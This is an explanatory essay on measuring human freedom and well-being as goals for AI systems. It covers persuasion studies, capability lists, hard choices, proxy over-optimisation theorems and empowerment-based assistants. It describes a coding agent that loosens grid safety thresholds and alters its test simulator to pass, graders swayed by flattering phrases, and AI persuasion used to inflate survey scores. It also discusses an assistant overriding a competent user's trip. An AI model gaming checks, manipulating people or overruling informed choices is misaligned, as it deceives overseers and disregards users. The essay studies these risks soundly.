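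Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and kept most of this lead after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. A final experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence.

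The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. An AI could therefore obey the forum post's honesty rule and still raise someone's freedom score by telling them many true facts about how much worse things are elsewhere.

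However, the effects had faded when the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The study also concerned policies and a small gift. People may be harder to persuade about how free they feel, since they know their own lives better than they know British policy.

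Even a temporary effect would be useful to an AI that could talk to people shortly before each survey. The post requires that tricking people into believing something take more effort than making it happen. A fifteen-minute conversation takes an AI very little effort, whereas getting someone out of debt or a bad marriage can take years. The AI would probably have to repeat the conversation each time, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect or make it grow.

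## Lists of indicators and capabilities

A woman whose family never let her study or work might still rate her freedom at 9 out of 10, so a survey that only asks people how free they feel would miss those restrictions. A list that also covered education and employment would include them. Some proposals therefore replace the single score with a list of things that people need or have reason to value. A longer list leaves out less, but somebody has to choose the items and decide what to do when improving one makes another worse.

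### The IEEE 7010 standard

In May 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 7010-2020, a standard for assessing how AI affects human well-being. IEEE (2020) lists it as active. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group that wrote the standard, explain how it works in *IEEE 7010*.

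The standard defines well-being as the "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing of individuals, communities and populations", with their economic needs met and a thriving environment around them. It divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (roughly, mood and emotion), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Each domain has sample indicators from established well-being research.

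The assessment has five steps. For the care home timetable, the developers would start by asking what the system is for, whom it might affect, and how it might help or harm them, and would put similar questions to residents, relatives and staff. They would then choose indicators for a dashboard, such as residents' moods, their contact with friends, and the hours worked by night staff, and record the source of each indicator and the reason for choosing it. Next they would collect data before and after the system is introduced, from the people it affects and from similar people elsewhere. They would use the results to improve the system, and then repeat the process.

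Stray could not find this kind of evaluation for Facebook's 2018 change. But it guides developers and is not an objective for a machine. If residents' moods rise from 6 to 7 while night staff work five more hours a week, the dashboard shows both changes, and the managers have to decide whether the improvement in mood justifies the extra hours. The standard doesn't fully specify what they should do with the results.

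It is also voluntary. IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard. Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies of its use when they wrote. Developers choose the indicators and may adapt them, so a company could pick those on which its product does well, although it would have to give reasons.

Freedom is not one of the twelve domains, and indicators of human rights are listed under the government domain. An assistant that quietly made most of a person's decisions might therefore score well on many of the indicators.

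### London and Heidari's account of benefit

Freedom is much more central to London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which turns Sen's idea of capability into a mathematical model. A person has resources x and personal characteristics c, and lives in social conditions s. A way of using the resources, f, produces a set of activities and states, b = f(x; s, c). For example, an older woman can read novels if she has learned to read, can get to a library, and lives in a society that has libraries and lets her use them. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all combinations of activities and states open to her.

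Some of these possible lives are unacceptable, such as one with books but no safe place to sleep. London and Heidari therefore set a minimum for each of the ten capabilities on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The lives in Q that meet every minimum form a smaller set, Q*, which London and Heidari call the person's real freedom.

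The model also includes the woman's own considered values. It rates each life on each of her goals, such as her career and her family, without adding the ratings together. One life beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Her maximal lives are those that no other available life beats.

An AI system may affect her only if it meets two conditions. It must leave at least one life in Q*, and for each of her maximal lives there must still be an available life that is at least as good on every goal. These conditions are not sufficient. To give her a meaningful benefit, the system must also improve her real freedom or her maximal lives. A voice-controlled speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone usually does neither. A system that helps her plan meals and shop as her memory declines might do both, because it could let her keep living independently.

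London and Heidari use the model to distinguish assistance from paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Suppose a man's daughter installs a device that reports his movements to her because she worries about his safety. If he values privacy more than safety, the device serves her idea of what is good for him instead of his own.

The two conditions leave some freedoms unprotected. An AI could meet both and still close off emigration to someone who doesn't want to emigrate, which a theorist of negative liberty would count as a loss of freedom. London and Heidari also treat a person's values as fixed, so their model doesn't cover a system that changes those values, as the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example did to Bob.

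### Choosing and applying the items

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile and that a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. They prefer to count the possible goals a person can reach. London and Heidari could accept much of this objection, since they say they don't currently intend anyone to automate their criteria. They offer their model as a common vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists.

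The existing lists differ. Nussbaum's includes play, which has no domain of its own in IEEE 7010, and omits satisfaction with life, which IEEE 7010 includes. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA framework covers only positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, so a care home could do well on all five while its residents' physical health got worse.

The two approaches also differ in who chooses what goes on the list. Under IEEE 7010, developers choose indicators after consulting the people affected, which can give the company too much power. London and Heidari take the minimum capabilities from a philosophical theory and leave everything above the minimum to each person's values. Anyone who rejects an item on their list may think this gives the philosopher too much power.

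Even when people agree on what belongs on a list, culture and circumstances complicate measuring it. In London and Heidari's model, the minimum doesn't depend on the society a person lives in, but what they need to reach it does. A job seeker may need a suit in one country and not in another, so the same income can give two people different opportunities. The minimum varies with personal characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of control over their environment. This avoids demanding the impossible, but a system could also appear to meet its obligations by underestimating what a disabled person can do.

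Lives that do well on different items are also hard to compare. Not combining the items into a single score avoids arbitrary weights but leaves many options unranked. If two options have independent random scores on k items, with no ties, the chance that one beats the other on every item is 2 × (1/2)^k. This is one half for two items, 1 in 512 for Nussbaum's ten, and 1 in 2,048 for the twelve IEEE domains. Real items are often correlated, so the problem is usually less severe. Still, adding items to make a list more complete tends to leave more options unranked.

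### A harmful choice freely made

Suppose Tomas, who is 74 and has had a heart attack, asks his AI assistant to book a two-week walk alone in the mountains. His doctor has explained the danger, and he understands it. The assistant controls his bookings and payments, so it could block the trip. Its designers have given it two indicators, each scored from 0 to 10, and it predicts these invented scores:

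| Indicator | Book the trip | Block the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 8 |
| Freedom | 9 | 4 |

If health has weight w and freedom has weight 1 − w, booking scores 9 − 4w and blocking scores 4 + 4w. The scores are equal when w is 0.625; the assistant books the trip if w is lower and blocks it if w is higher. A better heart scan might change the health scores and move this threshold, but it can't determine how much health should count. Adding a third indicator, such as satisfaction with life, would require another weight.

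If the designers asked Tomas for the weight, he would have reason to choose one below 0.625 because he wants to go, and the assistant might as well have followed his request. Using the average weight from a public survey would apply other people's priorities to his life.

On London and Heidari's account, blocking Tomas's trip would be unjustified because he already knows the risks. They hold that someone may override a competent adult's choice only if the person intervening knows what the adult would choose on reflection, the adult is unaware of a fact that would change the decision, there is no way to tell them in time, and the burden of intervening doesn't outweigh the risk. Their example is a man who drags a distracted friend off the wrong train.

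This verdict gives an informed choice priority over health before anyone looks at the scores. That seems right for Tomas, but it is a moral judgement that doesn't come from the indicators, and it isn't always easy to apply consistently. London and Heidari say that society can reasonably act against some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the tests for justified paternalism are met. But an experienced climber may understand the risks as well as Tomas understands his.

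The weighting problem arises again if Tomas is missing a fact. Suppose a new scan shows that his heart is much worse, but he is about to board the plane. The assistant can't reach him because he has switched off his phone, but it can cancel his ticket. Whether it should depends partly on how losing the trip compares with the added risk to his life, and partly on what he would have wanted had he known.

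The assistant would also have to tell a considered value from a passing wish. A lifelong walker and a man who has just quarrelled with his son might send the same request. Even an assistant that understood the difference might not know enough about Tomas to apply it. London and Heidari expect mistakes about people's values to be common, which is one reason they want AI systems to avoid paternalism where possible.

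### Ruth Chang on proxies and hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks some choices have no correct weighting. In a February 2025 talk, she argued that AI design rests on two mistakes about human values, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

One mistake is to use a non-evaluative proxy for an evaluative goal across a wide range of circumstances. For example, a company that wants to hire good candidates might use an algorithm that selects people whose CVs resemble those of its current staff. The goal requires judging how good someone is, but the resemblance is purely descriptive, so the algorithm may reject good candidates simply because they belong to groups the company rarely hired before. Chang argues that such proxies can't approximate values as circumstances change, and that more data and computing power won't necessarily solve the problem. She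 recommends small, specialised systems that mostly process facts about value directly, each for a distinct kind of normative problem.

This diagnosis fits smiles, Facebook comments and many other proxies well. The remedy is harder to carry out, because a machine needs some source of data about value. Experts could label candidates as good or bad, but experts can be prejudiced or mistaken. Their labels may be much better evidence than resemblance to current staff, but a system trained to predict them could still exploit the experts' errors. Evaluative data would probably narrow the gap between proxy and target without closing it.

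The other mistake is to assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that two options can instead be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and each is better in some respects, but overall neither is better and they aren't equal. Her examples include choosing between being a physician and an architect, or between living in the country and the city.

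A small improvement shows the difference between parity and equality. If two careers were exactly equal for someone, an extra £100 a year in one should decide the choice. For many people it wouldn't. But once a system has converted each career into a weighted total, any increase in one total breaks a tie, however the designers chose the weights.

A sceptic might say the person just doesn't know which career is better, or that "better" is vague. Chang replies that tossing a coin would then be a permissible way to choose, as far as the merits of the options go, but in a hard choice it never is. Her reply isn't decisive. People may be reluctant to toss a coin over a career because they hope more thought will reveal the better option.

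On Chang's view, a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives that option more value for them. For example, if Harry and Tom are on a par as partners for a woman, committing to a life with Harry makes him the best partner for her. A machine might predict her commitment but can't make it for her. Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and refer them to people. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes recruitment as one area where she hopes to use this approach.

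If walking in the mountains and staying at home are on a par for Tomas, no value of w is correct, and the assistant should leave the decision to him. Leaving the decision to one person works less well when a choice affects several people. The care home's managers can commit to happier residents even if night shifts get longer, but their commitment doesn't make the shifts better for the staff. The system would also need some way to recognise hard choices. If it referred too few to people, it would settle the rest using its weights, and if it referred too many, people might start approving its suggestions without reading them.

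### Agreement on concrete goods

The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that AI can support well-being even though philosophers, economists and psychologists have never agreed on what it is. People have managed to live well without a definition, and they largely agree that lives go better with supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth, and positive emotions. Developers could start with imperfect measures such as PERMA and keep revising them, and different communities could adapt AI systems to their own values.

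Nobody needs a theory of well-being to see that an app that helps lonely people find friends could be worthwhile, which is a good argument for building useful things. The measures can be rough if people check the results and change the app when something goes wrong.

But people who agree on the items may disagree on their weights. Tomas, his doctor and his daughter could all value health, freedom and family, and still want the assistant to do different things. The Gradient's approach also depends on more philosophy than it first appears to. The essay holds that all human benefit must ultimately lie in people's lived experience, a claim Nozick's experience machine was meant to challenge. This disagreement matters little for a friendship app but a great deal for a powerful system that could provide convincing simulated friends.

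### Turning lists into tests for language models

*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a research programme for AI that avoids harm and also supports flourishing. It draws on research that counts health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, but leaves users and communities to decide what a system should pursue.

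The paper distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts impose on them. One person might want an assistant that follows instructions, while another wants one that holds her to her long-term plans. London and Heidari give a similar example, in which someone going out drinking first installs software to stop himself from sending messages he would regret. Tomas could likewise tell his assistant in advance to block risky trips. But if he sincerely changed his mind, the assistant would have to choose between his earlier and later wishes, as Alice's did.

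Most benchmarks test for failures. HarmBench, for example, covers 510 harmful behaviours. A model that refused every request could do well on a test like this without helping anyone. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, HumanAgencyBench and HumaneBench aim instead to test whether language models support people's flourishing, agency or well-being.

To turn a list into a test of this kind, developers can write situations for each item, collect a model's replies, and have people or another language model grade them against written criteria. Writing the criteria raises the earlier disputes again. If Tomas's request were a test question, a grader checking whether the model respected his decisions would reward a reply that explained the danger and then booked the trip, but a grader checking only whether it protected his health might penalise the same reply.

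How the grades are combined can also change which model ranks first. In this invented example, the arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores.

| | Health | Relationships | Agency | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 62.4 |
| Model B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

The grades alone don't determine which model is better. Model A is better if strength in health and relationships can fully make up for weakness in agency, but Model B is better if a very low score on one item should count for more.

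An automated grader's agreement with human judges can also be misleading. If people approve of 90 replies out of 100, a grader that approves of everything will agree with them 90% of the time and miss all ten bad replies. Even a grader that matches people closely usually judges only what a model wrote, not what happened to anyone who took the model's advice.

These weaknesses would matter more if developers used the score as a reward signal. A model rewarded for encouraging relationships might answer a question about how to boil an egg by telling the user to call a friend. A model rewarded for respecting agency might merely add "but you know best", a kind of phrase that sometimes swayed the judge in Sharma and colleagues' study.

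A long list makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting a single item, but it also contains more items to exploit and still gives no credit for anything it leaves out. Besides checking the grader against human judgments before training, developers would need to have people grade new replies during training, keep some tests out of training, and follow real users over time, as IEEE 7010 recommends.

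## What happens when a maximised measure leaves something out

A system that maximises a list of indicators gets no credit for anything missing from the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which a system that keeps raising an incomplete measure can leave people worse off than if it had done nothing, and under some conditions there is no limit to how much worse.

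### The model and its theorem

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each representing something people care about. True utility, U, is the value of a state, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a cost function, C, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

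The designers can't write down U, so they give the system a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises when any of those attributes rises. The system then changes the world bit by bit to make the proxy as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation algorithm whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, maximising it gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14. In the researchers' own run of this example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting value whichever two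 attributes the proxy included.

Suppose the system has settled on a state where community well-being, which its measure omits, is above its lower bound. The system could lower well-being slightly, use the freed resources to raise revenue, and get a higher score, so it hadn't reached the maximum. If the system settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its lower bound.

That might not matter if the omitted attributes are unimportant. The main theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness. It concerns the set of all states that the resources allow and that have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. For every u, this set must include its own boundary and must not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

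Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For every utility level u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. When compactness holds, maximising the proxy can therefore make true utility arbitrarily low, given a low enough bound.

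Compactness leads to harm because it limits how high the proxy score can be among states worth at least u. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set, so one of these states has the highest score. From that state, if the lower bound allows it, the system can take a little more from the omitted attribute and raise an included one. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A system that pushes the score towards its maximum will eventually go past this point.

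Diminishing returns are one way to get compactness. Compactness holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, the utility added by each extra unit falls towards zero relative to its cost, and the cost of an extra unit never becomes negligible.

### Three hours a day in a care home

Suppose a care home can give each resident three hours of staff time a day. Staff spend *a* hours on her health, *c* hours on keeping her company, and *f* hours on her freedom, which here means helping her go where she likes and do what she chooses. So *a* + *c* + *f* = 3. True utility is ln *a* + ln *c* + ln *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so halving the time for any of the three always lowers utility by the same amount, however little time there was before. The AI that draws up the timetable maximises only ln *a* + ln *c*, because nobody has found a good way to measure freedom.

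The table also shows what happens if we replace the logarithms with square roots.

| Hours (a, c, f) | Proxy, logarithms | True utility, logarithms | Proxy, square roots | True utility, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.4, 1.4, 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.94 | 2.37 | 2.81 |
| 1.49, 1.49, 0.02 | 0.80 | −3.11 | 2.44 | 2.58 |
| Approaching 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.81 | Falls without limit | 2.45 | 2.45 |

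The first change helps the resident, who had too little care and company. The second raises the proxy again but leaves her only twelve minutes a day to spend as she chooses, which makes her worse off than at the start. If both are measured logarithmically, the proxy can then rise by only another 0.14 while true utility can fall without limit, so nearly all the harm comes from the last small gains in the proxy.

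With square roots, the loss is bounded. Even with no freedom at all, her total is 2.45, which is 0.38 below the start and 0.55 below the best. The AI makes the same changes in both cases, and only the assumed badness of a life without freedom differs. The mathematics can't tell us which assumption is right. (Strictly, neither case is an instance of the theorem, which needs a utility for negative amounts of each attribute as well.)

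### Neth's objections to compactness

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that maximising proxies is often harmful but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for predicting when it will be.

The theorem is too weak in one respect, because it predicts harm only if some lower bound is low enough. Suppose a law guarantees every resident half an hour a day for whatever she chooses. The AI then stops at 1.25, 1.25 and 0.5 hours, and the logarithmic total is −0.25, which is worse than the best timetable but better than the original one. Any guarantee above about 16 minutes would leave her better off than at the start.

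Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. The square-root example has such a limit, and the AI still makes the resident worse off.

Neth proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" requires every best possible state to have at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound, so maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state. "Actual Balance" requires some omitted attribute to be above its lower bound now, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound to be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. Both versions of the care home example meet both conditions.

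Proxies can do little harm, or even some good, when Actual Balance fails. A resident who starts with 0.1 hours of health care, 0.1 of company and 2.8 of freedom has a square-root total of only 2.31, so even a timetable with no freedom would be an improvement. Neth also accepts that proxies can help in the short run, and that measuring what we care about uses resources. In the square-root example, maximising the proxy instead of true utility loses 0.55. If measuring freedom would reduce utility by more than that, the home should stick with the proxy.

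Neth keeps the assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. In a real care home, residents who choose their own walks may stay healthier, so an AI maximising health and company would leave some time for walks, but only as much as health and company required.

Real systems may also give some weight to what the proxy omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which represents how far a system follows its evaluation instead of its designers' real goals. Omitted qualities still get less effort than they should, but the system need not abandon them. If λ is one half in the square-root example, and the evaluation gives health and company their true weights, the AI leaves the resident 20 minutes of freedom a day and her total is 2.89, slightly better than at the start.

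Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because each tool, and many pairs of tools, add qualities for developers to check. If each tool and every pair adds one quality, ten tools add 55 and a hundred add 5,050. Unless evaluation budgets grow as fast, the share of qualities that developers check falls towards zero. How much harm follows depends on how important the unchecked qualities are, which this argument doesn't establish.

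### Limiting change and updating the proxy

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes. The designers can then choose a proxy that increases only when true utility does. In the care home, f would stay at 2, and the AI could only divide the remaining hour between health and company. That hour is already evenly split, so the AI could do neither harm nor good. The remedy also requires the system to hold steady many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by restricting changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect holding them steady to remain difficult.

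Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, people review the results and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. This doesn't help with a wasteful system, which might destroy a great deal of freedom for a tiny gain in health before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from omitted attributes goes to included ones.

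The designers should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources that extra amount uses. In the logarithmic example, sensitivity is 1 divided by the number of hours. It starts at 2 for health and company and 0.5 for freedom, so the designers should leave out freedom at first. Once each attribute gets an hour, all three sensitivities are 1 and the designers should stop. The resulting timetable is the best possible in this example, but in general updating alone guarantees only improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can reach the best state if designers combine the remedies, always including the most and least sensitive attributes and keeping the rest constant.

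Updating also works only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from replacing the proxy. Neth adds that anyone who can measure every attribute's sensitivity can already measure true utility, and so hardly needs a proxy.

He suggests a less demanding version, in which people stop the system when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They would only need to know whether life is improving, but even that can be hard to tell. If residents seem unhappier in February, the cause may be the timetable or the weather. People must also be willing to stop the system. Facebook, for example, was slow to change its interaction score even after its staff had found problems.

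### Experiments on over-optimised reward models

A similar rise and fall appears in experiments on the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Because measuring it with real people would take a very large number of ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained proxy reward models on its scores, optimised replies against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell with too much optimisation. The shape of the curve depended on the optimisation method, and its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model.

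Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure in these experiments by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the optimised system's replies have moved from the original system's. For best-of-N sampling, the conventional formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Sharma and colleagues chose among 32 replies in their test for disempowerment, which gives a divergence of about 2.5.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They selected from up to 8,192 replies, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of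 ln M and the KL divergence. Optimising to a KL divergence much above ln M therefore brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Under this law, the achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The law fitted the results well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers used the gold model to find the best amount of optimisation for each proxy, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

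*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the methods it covers, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If true reward has risen and then started to fall, optimising harder won't raise it again, which is some help in deciding when to stop.

The reward models in these experiments fail for a different reason than the care home's proxy. They learned from limited data, so they score some replies too highly, and optimisation selects for those replies. More comparisons reduce these errors, but they can't add information that the people comparing the replies never saw, such as what happened to someone who followed the advice.

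### When optimisation breaks the link

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from maximising a proxy depends on extreme discrepancies between the proxy and the target. Their proof assumed that the discrepancy is unrelated to the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

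If the target and the discrepancy between proxy and target both follow bell curves, and the target varies more, selecting for ever higher proxy scores keeps raising the target, even as the correlation between proxy and target among the selected cases falls towards zero. For example, if the two are uncorrelated, with a variance of 2 for the target and 1 for the discrepancy, each extra point on the proxy raises the target by two thirds of a point on average. A weakening correlation therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has started to do harm.

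In their other case, large gaps between the measure and the target are most likely when the target is low, and selecting for high scores drives the target to its minimum. Competition for resources can produce the same pattern. In the care home, the highest scores for health and company are possible only when freedom is close to zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable system with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Its example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

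Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about even the most attainable outcome, and D measures how far an acceptable result lies above what a system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal. If the acceptable result is valued at 0.5 and the arbitrary goal's result at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the goal must then contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. They expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes.

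The danger therefore depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, but people's preferences probably generalise beyond such groups.

They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can provide, some proxy within that limit improves on the present if the system optimises it gently enough. The result requires only that some default policies sometimes turn out better than others. Gentle optimisation, a form of soft maximisation, makes higher-scoring policies more likely without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

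Other recent work tries to improve the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) counts a proxy as hackable if maximising it gives less true reward than the system's reference behaviour did, and proves that its corrected proxies are not hackable in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a system against a set of plausible proxies, which makes it harder to exploit an error in any one of them. But as Neth points out, a set of proxies can still leave something out. A timetable could score well on ten measures of health and company and still give a resident only twelve minutes a day for anything she chooses.

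## Freedom as influence over future events: empowerment

The care home's AI took away residents' freedom because its designers had no good way to measure it. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment that might help, although they were thinking about animals and robots. Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) quotes their reasoning. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. A single drive for control over the future might therefore serve all three.

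Other researchers have since built AI assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment instead of their own.

### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment depends on mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and is equally likely to choose any of them. Someone who didn't see her leave needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which room she is in, while someone who saw which door she took needs none. Her choice of door therefore carries 2 bits of information about where she ends up.

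Now suppose two of the doors lead to the same room. If she still uses each door a quarter of the time, her choice carries 1.5 bits. If she instead uses each of those two doors half as often as each of the others, all three rooms are equally likely and her choice carries log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. This is the most her choice can carry, so her empowerment is about 1.58 bits. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity because they can treat the world as a channel that carries messages from a person's actions to the future.

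In symbols, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, H is uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing A. The last term matters when actions have unreliable effects. Suppose a lift stops at a random floor whichever button the woman presses. She could end up in many places, but she has no influence over which one, so her empowerment is zero.

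When actions have reliable effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes a person can bring about. It then ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's count of options, and likewise ignores how much the options matter. A choice among four toothpastes scores 2 bits, while a choice among three careers scores 1.58. The designers must also decide which outcomes count as distinct and how far ahead to look. If their description of the world records which toothpaste is in the bathroom but not what job a person has, her choice of career adds nothing to her measured empowerment.

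A snowdrift that blocks someone's door can lower their empowerment as much as a hostile neighbour who blocks it, so the measure is closer to Sen's idea of freedom than to freedom as the absence of interference. But Sen cared about opportunities that people have reason to value, and empowerment doesn't measure value. Being subject to arbitrary power also doesn't lower empowerment in itself, so slaves may score highly if the calculation predicts that their well-meaning master will keep leaving them alone.

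### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant usually has to work out what someone wants before it can help, and it can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. This robot doesn't need a list of likely goals and, unlike Hibbard's machine, doesn't need to recognise happiness.

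The approach also favours help that leaves people in charge. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, it favours having a robot move the objects rather than carry the person past them, because only moving the objects makes the person's own actions more effective.

Du and colleagues first tested this in a small grid, where a simulated person walked towards a goal and an assistant could move blocks but couldn't see the goal. The assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The researchers compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. These are the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid:

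| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, real goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved on. Raising empowerment avoided this trap but took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. That protection is therefore worth the extra steps when an assistant has little idea what someone wants. The test also suited the empowerment method because the researchers placed the goals at random, so no destination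 mattered more than another in advance.

### The spread of end states

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in most realistic settings, so Du and colleagues used a cruder substitute when they tested their idea on people. The substitute simulates ten random sequences of actions and measures how spread out the final positions are, using their variance.

Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the landing site. Both versions of the copilot earned a reward for successful landings, and one also earned a small bonus for states from which the craft could reach widely spread positions. Each participant played 50 games with each version while the copilot continued to learn. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

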